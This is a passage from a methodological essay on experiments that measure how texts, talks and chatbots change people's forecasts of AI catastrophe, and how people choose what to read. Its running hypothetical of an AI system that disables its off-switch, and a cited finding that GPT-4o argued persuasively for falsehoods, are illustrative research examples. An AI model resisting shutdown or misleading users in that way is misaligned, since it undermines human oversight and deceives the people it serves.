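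Even when that assumption holds, the estimate gives more weight to people whose forecasts moved further. Suppose an essay raises half the participants' forecasts by 10 points, and these people donate 1 cent more per point. The other half move by only 2 points but donate 10 cents more per point. The average effect is 5.5 cents per point, but donations rise by 15 cents on average and forecasts by 6 points, so the estimate is 2.5 cents. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) reports that information often moves beliefs most among people whose behaviour depends least on those beliefs, which makes the usual estimates too small. The paper proposes a method that weights everyone equally, but the method requires assumptions about how closely people follow Bayes' rule.

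The estimate can even have the wrong sign when the researcher compares people who see a number with people who see no text. Suppose the number is an expert forecast of 5%. Half the people who see it start at 20% and fall to 14%. They give 2 cents less for each point their forecast falls, or 12 cents less in total. The other half start at 1% and rise to 2.6%. They give 10 cents more for each point their forecast rises, or 16 cents more in total. On average, forecasts fall by 2.2 points and donations rise by 2 cents. The estimate therefore suggests that worry makes people less generous, even though everyone in the example gives more as they become more worried.

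*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) explains that some people can receive negative weights in this way unless researchers make further assumptions about how people update. In this example, showing one group 1% and the other 6% would solve the problem. With a learning rate of 0.4, both kinds of participant would end up with beliefs 2 points higher in the second group than in the first, and the estimate would be 6 cents per point, the true average.

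### Ten arguments and a sham

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" poll of the American public. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then saw one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

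One of the eleven arguments was a sham. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. This is a stricter control than an unrelated article because its readers, like those of the real arguments, expect to read about a danger.

In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their probability estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The genuine arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points.

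If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1% of the time. One at least as uneven as the main round's would occur about 7% of the time, so the rise is less certain than the earlier fall. The counterarguments are the most plausible reason for the reversal, but the comparison is between separate rounds with different participants. Randomly showing the counterarguments to half the participants in a single round would be a better test. A commenter on the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which could be a third arm.

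The music argument, which was the sham, ranked third from last at raising probabilities but third at being compelling. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But if the 500 people were spread evenly, only about 45 saw each argument. At the overall rates, about nine of them would raise their probability and seven would lower it, so two or three people could easily change the ranking. A larger version should show the sham to roughly three times as many people as any other argument, because all ten comparisons depend on it.

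The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent came next. The argument from expert opinion did worst. The statement that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction was meant to be alarming, but 5% was lower than most participants' first answers, which had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. As another commenter pointed out, people may simply have moved toward the 5%. With a learning rate of 0.4, someone who started at 24% would fall to 16.4%.

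The response format also affected answers. Participants using a slider changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower first answers, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. They changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, which is surprising because a range as wide as 5–25% should hide small changes. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then changed their answer from 26% to 0%.

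Asking people directly whether a text changed their minds produces much larger apparent effects. In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts about AI risk. Afterward, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. But Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand, and every participant read a warning. With no group that read something else, random assignment only allows comparisons between the four texts, which showed no significant difference. People who say they are more concerned may also mean only that they found the text worrying.

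### Longer readings for AI experts

AI experts may respond differently, since many of them have already heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published papers or professional experience in machine learning. About 10% of those he emailed took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage, and rated the statements again. The statements included "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

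The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why advanced AI might not do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. A third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, vividly described a near-future scenario. The control was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI. It did not mention human-level AI or existential risk.

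Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found no clear effect. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article drew similar responses. Field suggests that experts have coherent worldviews that are hard to change, and that some may be defensive.

The survey was too small to establish this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.8, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Agreement with some statements also had little room to rise. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The 24 people who dropped out could also have biased the comparison, if those who disliked an alarming text were more likely to leave.

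Field also found that experts who knew terms from AI safety research were more concerned. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves, had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. He infers that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity, but people who were already worried have more reason to learn the terms. The randomly assigned readings were a better test of whether exposure to the arguments raises concern, though one short passage is a weak substitute for years of familiarity.

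### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people in the US and UK, which was enough to detect small effects. They recorded 69 hypotheses in advance. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't explain the results.

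The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale. A star marks the effects that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
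| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The studies mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The best evidence of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment and didn't recur in Study 3. The Study 3 results for immediate harm are precise enough to rule out a fall of much more than 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, agrees that this counts against distraction in individuals. It adds that funding and regulators' attention could still shift away from present harms, which a survey experiment can't test.

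The results are less informative about how likely people think catastrophe is. People rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, but someone can believe that AI could become able to kill everyone without believing that it will do so. The original question mixed the two by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after Study 1 and added separate questions about impact and likelihood within ten years. The effect also depends on the scale. In Study 3, it was about 6% of the range on the five-point scale but only 3% on the ten-point one.

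Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so people are likely to dismiss blunt warnings about extinction. In the experiments, ratings of existential harm rose, which should not have happened if most readers had dismissed the headlines. The claim could still be true of blunter messages, or defensiveness could still keep people from acting on the risk.

### Information from a chatbot

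A chatbot, unlike a fixed text, can answer each participant's objections. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the belief. Afterward, confidence was 10 points lower for conspiracy theories and 5 points lower for the other beliefs.

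The researchers randomly told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They used a regression like the one above, predicting the second rating from the condition and the first rating, and found that the label had no significant effect on the second rating. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held even when assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

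Every participant had a conversation, so the random assignment tests the effect of the label, and the 10-point drop is only a before-and-after change. The researchers also excluded people who were less than 50% confident at the start, and some of those who remained would probably have given a lower second rating even without a conversation.

Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to GPT-4o. In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. Participants who were initially wrong switched in 75% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and those who were initially right switched in 51% when it argued for the falsehood. In the other condition, two AI advisers argued for opposite sides, and accuracy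 rose from 63% to 70%. Researchers could score these changes because fact-checkers had already settled the claims. With AI catastrophe, they can measure whether a chatbot changed someone's forecast, but not whether it made the forecast more accurate.

When a chatbot discusses AI risk, its own behavior is also evidence about that risk. A participant who finds it unexpectedly clever may conclude that dangerous AI is closer, even if its arguments are poor. Another may find it polite and helpful and become less worried, even if it argues that AI could kill everyone. People may also suspect that a company trained it to play down the danger or to exaggerate how powerful its products are. Boissin and colleagues' finding that the label made no difference may not apply to AI risk, because a chatbot's abilities are not evidence about most conspiracy theories.

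To separate the messenger from the message, a researcher could randomly assign people to four groups. These average second forecasts are invented:

| | About AI risk | About beekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a chatbot | 16% | 12% |
| Article by a human author | 14% | 10% |

Talking to the chatbot about beekeeping leaves people 2 points higher than reading an article about it, so talking to an AI has an effect by itself. Discussing AI risk instead of beekeeping adds 4 points in either format. A researcher who compared only the chatbot on AI risk with the article on beekeeping would find a difference of 6 points and attribute all of it to the arguments.

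Conversations also differ between participants. A sceptic may ask for evidence while a worried person asks what governments can do, so they read different arguments even though they are in the same arm. The experiment then estimates the effect of being offered a chatbot with certain instructions. The transcripts can't show which argument caused that effect, because participants' questions influenced what they read. To test a particular argument, the researcher can have the chatbot deliver a fixed text and take no questions, but this removes its main advantage over an essay.

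## Recording what people choose to read

Researchers can record what participants choose to read by offering a menu of fixed texts, which keeps each text the same for everyone who picks it. Participants who question a chatbot also partly choose what they read, but no two conversations are alike. In the menu design, participants give a first forecast, see a list of texts about AI risk, pick one, read it and forecast again. The first forecast has to come before the menu because even the titles could influence it.

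### Building the menu

Four texts are enough for most purposes. Two could warn of catastrophe and two could present the risk as small. On each side, one text would make an argument and the other would report experiments on AI systems, so participants who prefer experiments could choose them without changing sides. If the menu had only an alarming argument and a reassuring experiment, the researcher couldn't tell whether participants who chose the experiment preferred experiments or reassurance. Twelve texts would offer more variety, but 600 participants would average only 50 readers per text, with far fewer for the unpopular ones.

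The mix of texts also affects what counts as an unusual choice. If three of the four texts are warnings, people who pick at random choose a warning 75% of the time. Sceptics who choose one 65% of the time may look open-minded, but they chose warnings less often than people picking at random would.

All the texts should be equally long, since people may choose a short one merely because it is short. Quality is harder to match because people think better of texts they agree with. Suppose worried raters give a warning 6 out of 7 and a reassuring essay 4, while sceptics give the opposite scores. If 80% of the raters are worried, the warning will average 5.6 and the reassuring essay 4.4. The researcher should therefore recruit equal numbers of worried and sceptical raters, and hide the titles and authors from them.

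Some participants click whichever text comes first. If 20% do so and the order of the four texts is random, these clicks add 5 percentage points to each text's share. A text that 40% of the attentive participants prefer then gets 37% of all choices, and one that 10% prefer gets 13%. Random order keeps these clicks from favoring any one text, but they still shrink the gap between the two from 30 points to 24.

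The menu also needs an option to read nothing. Without it, someone who would never open any of the texts has to pick one, and the researcher mistakes this for a preference. But if reading takes ten minutes and participants usually earn $12 an hour, skipping it saves them time worth $2. The researcher can remove this incentive by giving people who decline an unrelated task of the same length, though saving time is also one reason people skip such articles in ordinary life.

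### When a title names a side

The title "AI researcher warns that AI may resist being switched off" reveals the text's topic, its conclusion and its author's profession. A sceptic who is curious about the topic can't choose the text without choosing a warning. To measure how much this matters, a researcher can randomly show participants one of two truthful titles for the same text. These results are invented:

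| Share choosing the text | "Would AI resist being switched off?" | "AI researcher warns that AI may resist being switched off" |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 30% | 15% |
| Worried participants | 30% | 45% |

With the neutral title, sceptics and worried participants are equally interested in the text. The other title creates a gap of 30 percentage points between them, which a researcher who used only that title might interpret as a difference in curiosity about the argument. If the groups are equally large, 30% of all participants choose the text under either title, so the researcher can see the title's effect only by analysing the groups separately.

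A third title, "AI researcher discusses whether AI would resist being switched off", would reveal the author's profession but not their conclusion. Neutral titles are best for learning which topics interest people, but less useful for predicting what people would read elsewhere, where headlines usually reveal a side.

### Measuring choice and attention

A first choice is easy to record, and participants have a reason to choose carefully because they will have to read what they pick. But it doesn't show how strongly they preferred that text or which one they would have picked second. Participants who realise their choices are being studied may also pick the opposing side's text to look open-minded. In *Anticipating AI*, Fossett (2026) registered a trial on beliefs about AI progress and decisions about learning, but withheld the design from the public so that participants wouldn't discover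 it before the study ended.

A full ranking shows the second choice too, but participants may order the bottom of the list carelessly if only the top position matters. To discourage this, the researcher can announce that a computer will draw two of the four texts at random and that participants will read whichever they ranked higher. Any of the six possible pairs could be drawn, so every position could affect which text they read.

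Time on the page helps identify people who didn't read. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word text takes four minutes, so someone who leaves after 30 seconds has at most skimmed it. Long times are harder to interpret, because a participant who spends 20 minutes may be fascinated, confused or doing something else. Survey software can record whether the page was the active window, which shows when people switched to another site but not when they left the room.

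Splitting the text into short pages shows where people stop. If sceptics open a warning as often as anyone else but leave after the second page, the title didn't put them off. They may have found the argument weak, become upset, or decided they had understood it. Asking readers one question when they leave can help distinguish these reasons. Page breaks may encourage people to stop, so every text should have the same number.

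Comprehension questions test whether participants took in what they read. With three questions and four possible answers to each, someone who guesses has a 16% chance of getting at least two right. People who already know the subject will do better than that without reading, so the questions should concern details found only in the text, such as the name of a system in one of its examples. Announcing the questions in advance makes people read more carefully.

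Willingness to pay measures the strength of a preference in money. Participants state the most they would pay for a text, and a computer draws a random price. Those who stated at least that price buy the text at the price drawn. Someone who values a text at 60 cents but says $1 might have to pay 80 cents, and if they say 40 cents they might miss the chance to buy it for 50, so participants do best by stating their true value. To measure avoidance, the researcher can ask for the smallest bonus that would persuade someone to read the text.

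A person who demands 50 cents to read a warning may just dislike reading. If they also demand 40 cents to read an equally long article on beekeeping, only 10 cents of the 50 reflects the warning's content. The way researchers describe the choice also affects what people will pay. *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* (2020) reports an experiment on information that couldn't help anyone make a decision. People paid to get it when the researchers described the choice as one between sources of information, but paid to avoid it when they described it as a choice between lotteries with several stages.

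The price people will pay for a report also depends on how well they judge the value of information. If a correct answer to a question with two equally likely answers earns $10, a source that is right 70% of the time is worth $2 and one that is right 90% of the time is worth $4. In a laboratory experiment, Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that people respond too little to increases in accuracy and disproportionately prefer information that may give them certainty. They attribute both errors mainly to the way people update their beliefs. Some people also consistently changed their beliefs more than others in response to information. Someone who offers little for an excellent report on AI may therefore want to learn but expect the report to change their mind less than it should.

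### Choosing to learn or to agree

A sceptic might choose a reassuring essay because she expects to learn most from it, wants to agree with it, would find a warning upsetting, or thinks it looks easier to read. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) describes an experiment that separates the first two reasons. In it, 344 people learned how many of the 20 balls in an urn were green and how many were orange, and were offered $10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers, each biased toward a different colour. They knew exactly how often each adviser would mislead them or stay silent.

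A question about AI can use the same probabilities. Suppose researchers have tested whether an AI system would disable its off-switch, and participants earn a bonus for guessing whether it did. A sceptic thinks there is a 25% chance that it did. She can read a report by a sceptical reviewer or a worried one, both of whom know the result.

In the first menu, reviewers sometimes make false claims. If the system disabled the switch, the sceptical reviewer has a 30% chance of denying it. If the system left the switch alone, the worried reviewer has a 30% chance of claiming otherwise. Each is always truthful when the result suits them. In the second menu, nobody makes false claims, but reviewers may leave the result out. They include a result that suits them 70% of the time and an unwelcome one 30% of the time. The sceptic's best possible chances of guessing correctly are:

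| Menu | No report | Sceptical reviewer | Worried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 75% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Omissions | 75% | 82.5% | 92.5% |

In the first menu, the sceptical reviewer misleads her only if the system disabled the switch and he denies it, a probability of 25% × 30%, or 7.5%. For the worried reviewer, the probability of misleading her is 75% × 30%, or 22.5%. In the second menu, she should guess that the system left the switch alone unless the report shows otherwise. She will then be wrong only if the system disabled the switch and the report omits it. The probability of this is 25% × 30%, or 7.5%, with the worried reviewer and 25% × 70%, or 17.5%, with the sceptical one.

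A sceptic who wants the most useful report should therefore choose the sceptical reviewer from the first menu and the worried reviewer from the second. A sceptic who wants agreement chooses the sceptical reviewer both times, and one who wants to hear the other side chooses the worried reviewer both times. The remaining pattern, the worried reviewer and then the sceptical one, gives a sceptic the best chance of a report that settles the question beyond doubt.

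Participants chose the more useful adviser 64% of the time when advisers could make false claims and 52% of the time when advisers could omit information. They understood the task, since they chose correctly in 89% of control problems, where one adviser was clearly better. A statistical model assigned 81% of participants to one of the four patterns. Of these, 37% sought the most useful adviser, 34% sought agreement, 17% sought disagreement and 12% sought certainty. A researcher who offered only the false-claims menu would have seen the first two groups make the same choice, and might have concluded that 71% of these participants wanted agreement.

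People who sought agreement achieved 41% of the largest possible improvement in their guesses. Charness and colleagues also assigned advisers to some participants, and used those participants' guesses to estimate that the agreement-seekers would have achieved 77% if they had always chosen the better adviser. Participants had no reason to prefer orange balls, and many defended their rule as a good strategy. A sceptic who picks a reassuring essay may likewise mistakenly believe that it's the best way to learn.

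### Distress and effort

Sceptics can't show whether people want agreement or comfort, because a reassuring report offers them both. The researcher also needs worried participants, for whom the two conflict. If they think there is a 75% chance that the system disabled the switch, the four reasons lead to these choices of reviewer:

| Reason | Sceptic, false claims | Sceptic, omissions | Worried reader, false claims | Worried reader, omissions |
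|---|---|---|---|---|
| To learn most | Sceptical | Worried | Worried | Sceptical |
| To agree | Sceptical | Sceptical | Worried | Worried |
| To avoid bad news | Sceptical | Sceptical | Sceptical | Sceptical |
| To save effort | Shorter report | Shorter report | Shorter report | Shorter report |

A worried reader who picks the sceptical reviewer twice could be avoiding bad news, or could always want to hear the other side. Giving the same person the urn task helps distinguish these explanations, since a green ball is no more upsetting than an orange one. If they seek disagreement there too, they probably didn't pick the sceptical reviewer for comfort.

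Some people want to protect their hopes, which isn't quite the same as avoiding bad news. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* reports that people would pay less for complete information than for a source whose good news was rare but highly informative and whose bad news left some uncertainty. In the AI example, someone with this preference would choose the worried reviewer from the first menu, because his bad news might be false but his good news never is. From the second menu, they would choose the sceptical reviewer. These choices are also the most useful ones for worried readers but the least useful for sceptics, so the researcher again needs both groups.

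To test whether effort affects which report people choose, the researcher can randomly assign which one takes three minutes to read and which takes twelve. If 40% choose the sceptical reviewer when his report is the longer one and 60% when it is the shorter one, effort affects the choice. The average of the two figures, 50%, then suggests no overall preference for either reviewer.

People may also read more about AI in a survey than they would elsewhere. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* reports five experiments with 2,361 people, who were more inclined to seek information when a question felt important or was on their minds, and when they expected good news. Asking for a forecast of extinction puts the question on people's minds just before they see the menu. Making half the participants wait a week between the forecast and the menu would show how much this raises the share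 who read.

### Essays of unknown accuracy

Nobody knows how often an essay on AI catastrophe would mislead its readers, so participants have to judge its accuracy. A sceptic may choose a reassuring essay because they expect other sceptics to be more accurate, even if they don't care whether the essay agrees with them. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, addressed this problem by changing what people believed about a real newspaper, the Boston Herald.

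They told about 5,000 Biden and Trump voters about official reports that contained one finding helpful to each party. One report estimated that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but cost 1.4 million jobs. The Herald had published one article that mentioned only the jobs and another that mentioned both findings, and the researchers randomly told each participant about one of them. A second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan and an article that left out the finding favourable to Republicans. Participants could then sign up for a newsletter of the Herald's articles. Between 18% and 19% of those who learned about balanced coverage in the cases where bias reduced demand significantly did so. The table shows how biased coverage changed sign-ups, in percentage points:

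| Voters | Coverage favoured Republicans | Coverage favoured Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | −8.6 | −2.6 |
| Trump | +0.5 | −5.2 |

If readers cared only about accuracy, bias in either direction should have put off both voter groups. If they cared only about agreement, bias in their favour should have attracted them, but it didn't significantly increase sign-ups in either group. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives are about equally important. A difference this large between a group's two results would arise by chance about 2% of the time for Biden voters and 8% for Trump voters, so the evidence for Trump voters is weaker. The two kinds of bias also came with different policies, which could account for part of the difference.

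A study of AI risk could use the superforecasters' and experts' extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The researcher would need an outlet that had actually published one article with both groups' forecasts and others with only one group's. Asking participants why they signed up would be less reliable. In the newspaper experiments, people who had learned about biased coverage mentioned accuracy less often and gave vaguer reasons. Chopra and colleagues think this helped them keep a good opinion of themselves.

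People can also choose different texts because they disagree about what is informative. In *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Fuster, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2022), participants could buy information to help them forecast US home prices, and the researchers varied its cost. Participants valued their preferred information highly and used it when they got it, but they disagreed about which information to buy. Making information cheaper therefore did not make their forecasts more similar.

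The same could happen with forecasts of extinction. Suppose everyone starts at 3%, has a learning rate of 0.4, and is free to choose which forecast to see. Half trust forecasting records and choose the superforecasters' 1%, while the other half trust specialists and choose the experts' 6%. The first half move to 2.2% and the second half to 4.2%. The two groups end up two points apart, even though nobody chose a forecast because it agreed with their own.

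## Separating the effect of reading from the kind of person who reads

People who choose to hear about AI risk differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups afterward confuses the effect of the information with those differences. Comparing each person's answers before and after avoids part of the problem, and Kestin and Soares did this at the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

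About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered an anonymous survey before the event and 113 answered one after it. Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. In this group, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

### What the Harvard survey shows

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 a lower one. With each range counted as its midpoint, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, or 6.4 points. The median is the 45th of the 89 sorted answers, so if it was just below the 60% boundary, a few people crossing that boundary could move it by a whole range.

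There was no comparison group, so something other than the arguments may have caused the rise. News is an unlikely cause, because only about an hour passed between the surveys. But attendees had spent that hour thinking about a probability that some may never have estimated before. The organisers had also told them that the survey would compare views before and after the event, and some may have wanted to be polite to the speaker.

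Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. They calculated it from the 35 people who changed their answers, by comparing the hypothesis that 83% of changes are upward (the share they observed) with the hypothesis that changes are equally likely to go up or down. This is good evidence that answers rose, but politeness could have produced the same ratio. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who raised their probability tended to become more confident, which they consider a sign of real updating. However, someone who wanted to look convinced would also raise both answers.

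Voluntary attendance mainly limits who the result applies to. Each person's second answer is compared with their own first answer, so the audience's starting median of about 50% doesn't inflate the 6.4-point rise. The event could have had a quite different effect on people who stayed at home, since 73 of the 89 said they had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject. A further problem is that 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 people was 4.4 points.

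The most striking result is the difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change the views of newcomers. But they asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have affected the answers. Suppose 60 people would all have said "a moderate amount" beforehand, and 20 of them raise their estimates. Ten of these 20 are so surprised by the arguments that they now say they had heard only "a little". Of the 40 whose estimates don't change, ten hear nothing new and now say "a great deal". The share who raised their estimates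 is then 100% in the "a little" group, 25% in the "moderate" group and 0% in the "great deal" group, though all 60 began with the same familiarity.

The familiarity groups at Harvard gave similar estimates before the event, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that the event caused the later difference. But the invented groups would also have similar first estimates, as long as surprise was unrelated to those estimates. Moving the familiarity question to the first survey would have solved the problem without adding any questions.

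Soares gave the talk and wrote the study with Kestin, so he had an interest in the result when they chose the questions and interpreted the answers. Attendees who knew the survey was partly his had another reason to answer politely. His involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, and the paper gives enough detail for readers to recalculate the likelihood ratio.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the other weaknesses, including self-selection, missing responses, coarse answer ranges, the small number of experts and self-reported familiarity. They also say that anonymity reduces social pressure but can't eliminate it, and that one event with one speaker may not represent others. Even so, they write that the event "produced" the increases. It would be safer to say that attendees' answers rose during the evening.

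If more people had wanted to attend than the room could hold, the organisers could have drawn lots for the seats and surveyed the losers as well. The difference between winners' and losers' answers would estimate the event's effect on people who wanted to go, but not on everyone else.

### Text, no text and free choice

*Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection* (Gaines and Kuklinski, 2011) proposed a design that estimates both effects. The researcher randomly assigns participants to one of three arms, in which they read a text, don't read it, or choose whether to read it. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) traces the idea to a 1989 proposal for medical trials and notes that Gaines and Kuklinski applied it to political attack ads.

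Call the people who would read the text if given the choice "choosers", and let *a* be their share of the sample. The researcher can't identify the choosers in the first two arms, but random assignment means that every arm contains about the same share of them. Everyone else goes without the text in both the choice arm and the no-text arm, so they contribute the same amount to both averages. The two averages therefore differ only because the choosers read the text in one arm and not in the other. Dividing the difference by the choosers' share gives the effect on them:

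effect on choosers = (choice mean − no-text mean) / a

The choosers read the text in both the text arm and the choice arm, so any difference between those two arms comes from everyone else:

effect on the rest = (text mean − choice mean) / (1 − a)

Suppose 40% of people in the choice arm read an essay on AI risk. The average second forecast is 20% in the text arm, 15% in the no-text arm and 16% in the choice arm. The essay then raises forecasts by (16 − 15) / 0.4 = 2.5 points among people who choose to read it and by (20 − 16) / 0.6 = 6.7 points among the rest. The average effect of 20 − 15 = 5 points does not show this difference. *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* reports a similar result from an experiment on political messages, where effects differed between people who would have chosen different messages and random assignment alone did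 not reveal it.

A researcher who had only the choice arm might compare people who read the essay with people who didn't. Suppose choosers would average 27% without the essay and the rest would average 7%. The arms then look like this:

| Arm | Choosers (40%) | The rest (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| Text | 29.5% | 13.7% | 20% |
| Choice | 29.5% | 7% | 16% |

In the choice arm, readers' forecasts average 29.5% and non-readers' average 7%. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that the essay raised forecasts by 22.5 points. It raised readers' forecasts by only 2.5 points, and the other 20 points are a difference between the two groups that existed before anyone read the essay.

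The formulas assume that a text has the same effect on someone whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. This may be false, because people may read more carefully when they choose the text. Suppose the essay raises choosers' forecasts by 5 points if they choose it but by only 2.5 points if it is assigned. The choice mean is then 17%, and the first formula gives (17 − 15) / 0.4 = 5 points, which is correct for reading by choice. But the second formula gives (20 − 17) / 0.6 = 5 points for everyone else, when the true effect is 6.7 points.

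Merely offering the essay can also change people's forecasts. If its title raises the forecasts of those who decline it by one point, the mean in the choice arm rises from 16% to 16.6%, and the estimated effect on those who choose to read it rises from 2.5 to 4 points. Showing the title to all three arms before assigning anyone would prevent this.

Dividing by *a* also magnifies chance errors. If 5% of people choose the essay, an error of half a point in the difference between two arms becomes 10 points in the estimated effect on choosers. The software page *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments* gives an example from the original data, on Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The estimated average effect was −5.6 points, with a standard error of 5.1. The estimate for choosers was −9.5, with a standard error of 13.1, so the data were compatible with anything from a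 fall of about 35 points to a rise of about 16. These designs need much larger samples than an experiment that estimates only the average effect.

### Who counts as a chooser

Whether someone chooses an essay depends on what else they could do. Srinivasan points out that this can reverse a study's conclusions. Suppose a fifth of participants are keen to read an essay on AI risk, and it would raise their forecasts by 8 points. Another two-fifths are lukewarm and wouldn't change their forecasts. The remaining two-fifths are reluctant, but the essay would raise their forecasts by 4 points. If the alternative is a dull form, the keen and lukewarm people choose the essay. If it is a comedy clip, only the keen people do:

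| Alternative | Share choosing the essay | Effect on choosers | Effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull form | 60% | 2.7 points | 4 points |
| Comedy clip | 20% | 8 points | 2 points |

The essay seems to work better on people who avoid it when the alternative is the form, but better on people who choose it when the alternative is the clip. Both conclusions are correct for the groups they describe, so a researcher who wants to know the effect of publishing an essay in a newspaper should offer alternatives like those a newspaper reader would have.

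Srinivasan suggests asking everyone for the smallest payment they would accept to see a message, before randomly assigning them to see it or something else. The researcher can then compare the message's effect on people who would accept 10 cents with its effect on people who want a dollar. The payment people ask for doesn't depend on what the alternative is.

Srinivasan tried this on 883 Americans with one-minute ads about gun control. An ad for stricter laws had no clear effect on average. Among the third of participants who asked for the least money, the ad moved gun laws up by 0.33 places in a ranking of five issues, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.66. This result could easily be due to chance, because the interval nearly includes zero and he estimated separate effects for two ads, two outcomes and three groups. An ad against gun control reduced support for it by similar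 amounts in all three groups.

The method can't estimate effects on the most reluctant people, because researchers can't make someone watch an ad for less than the price they named. Srinivasan excluded 60 of the 883 people for this reason. Someone may also name a low price because they need money rather than because they would watch the ad in ordinary life.

### Asking for the preference first

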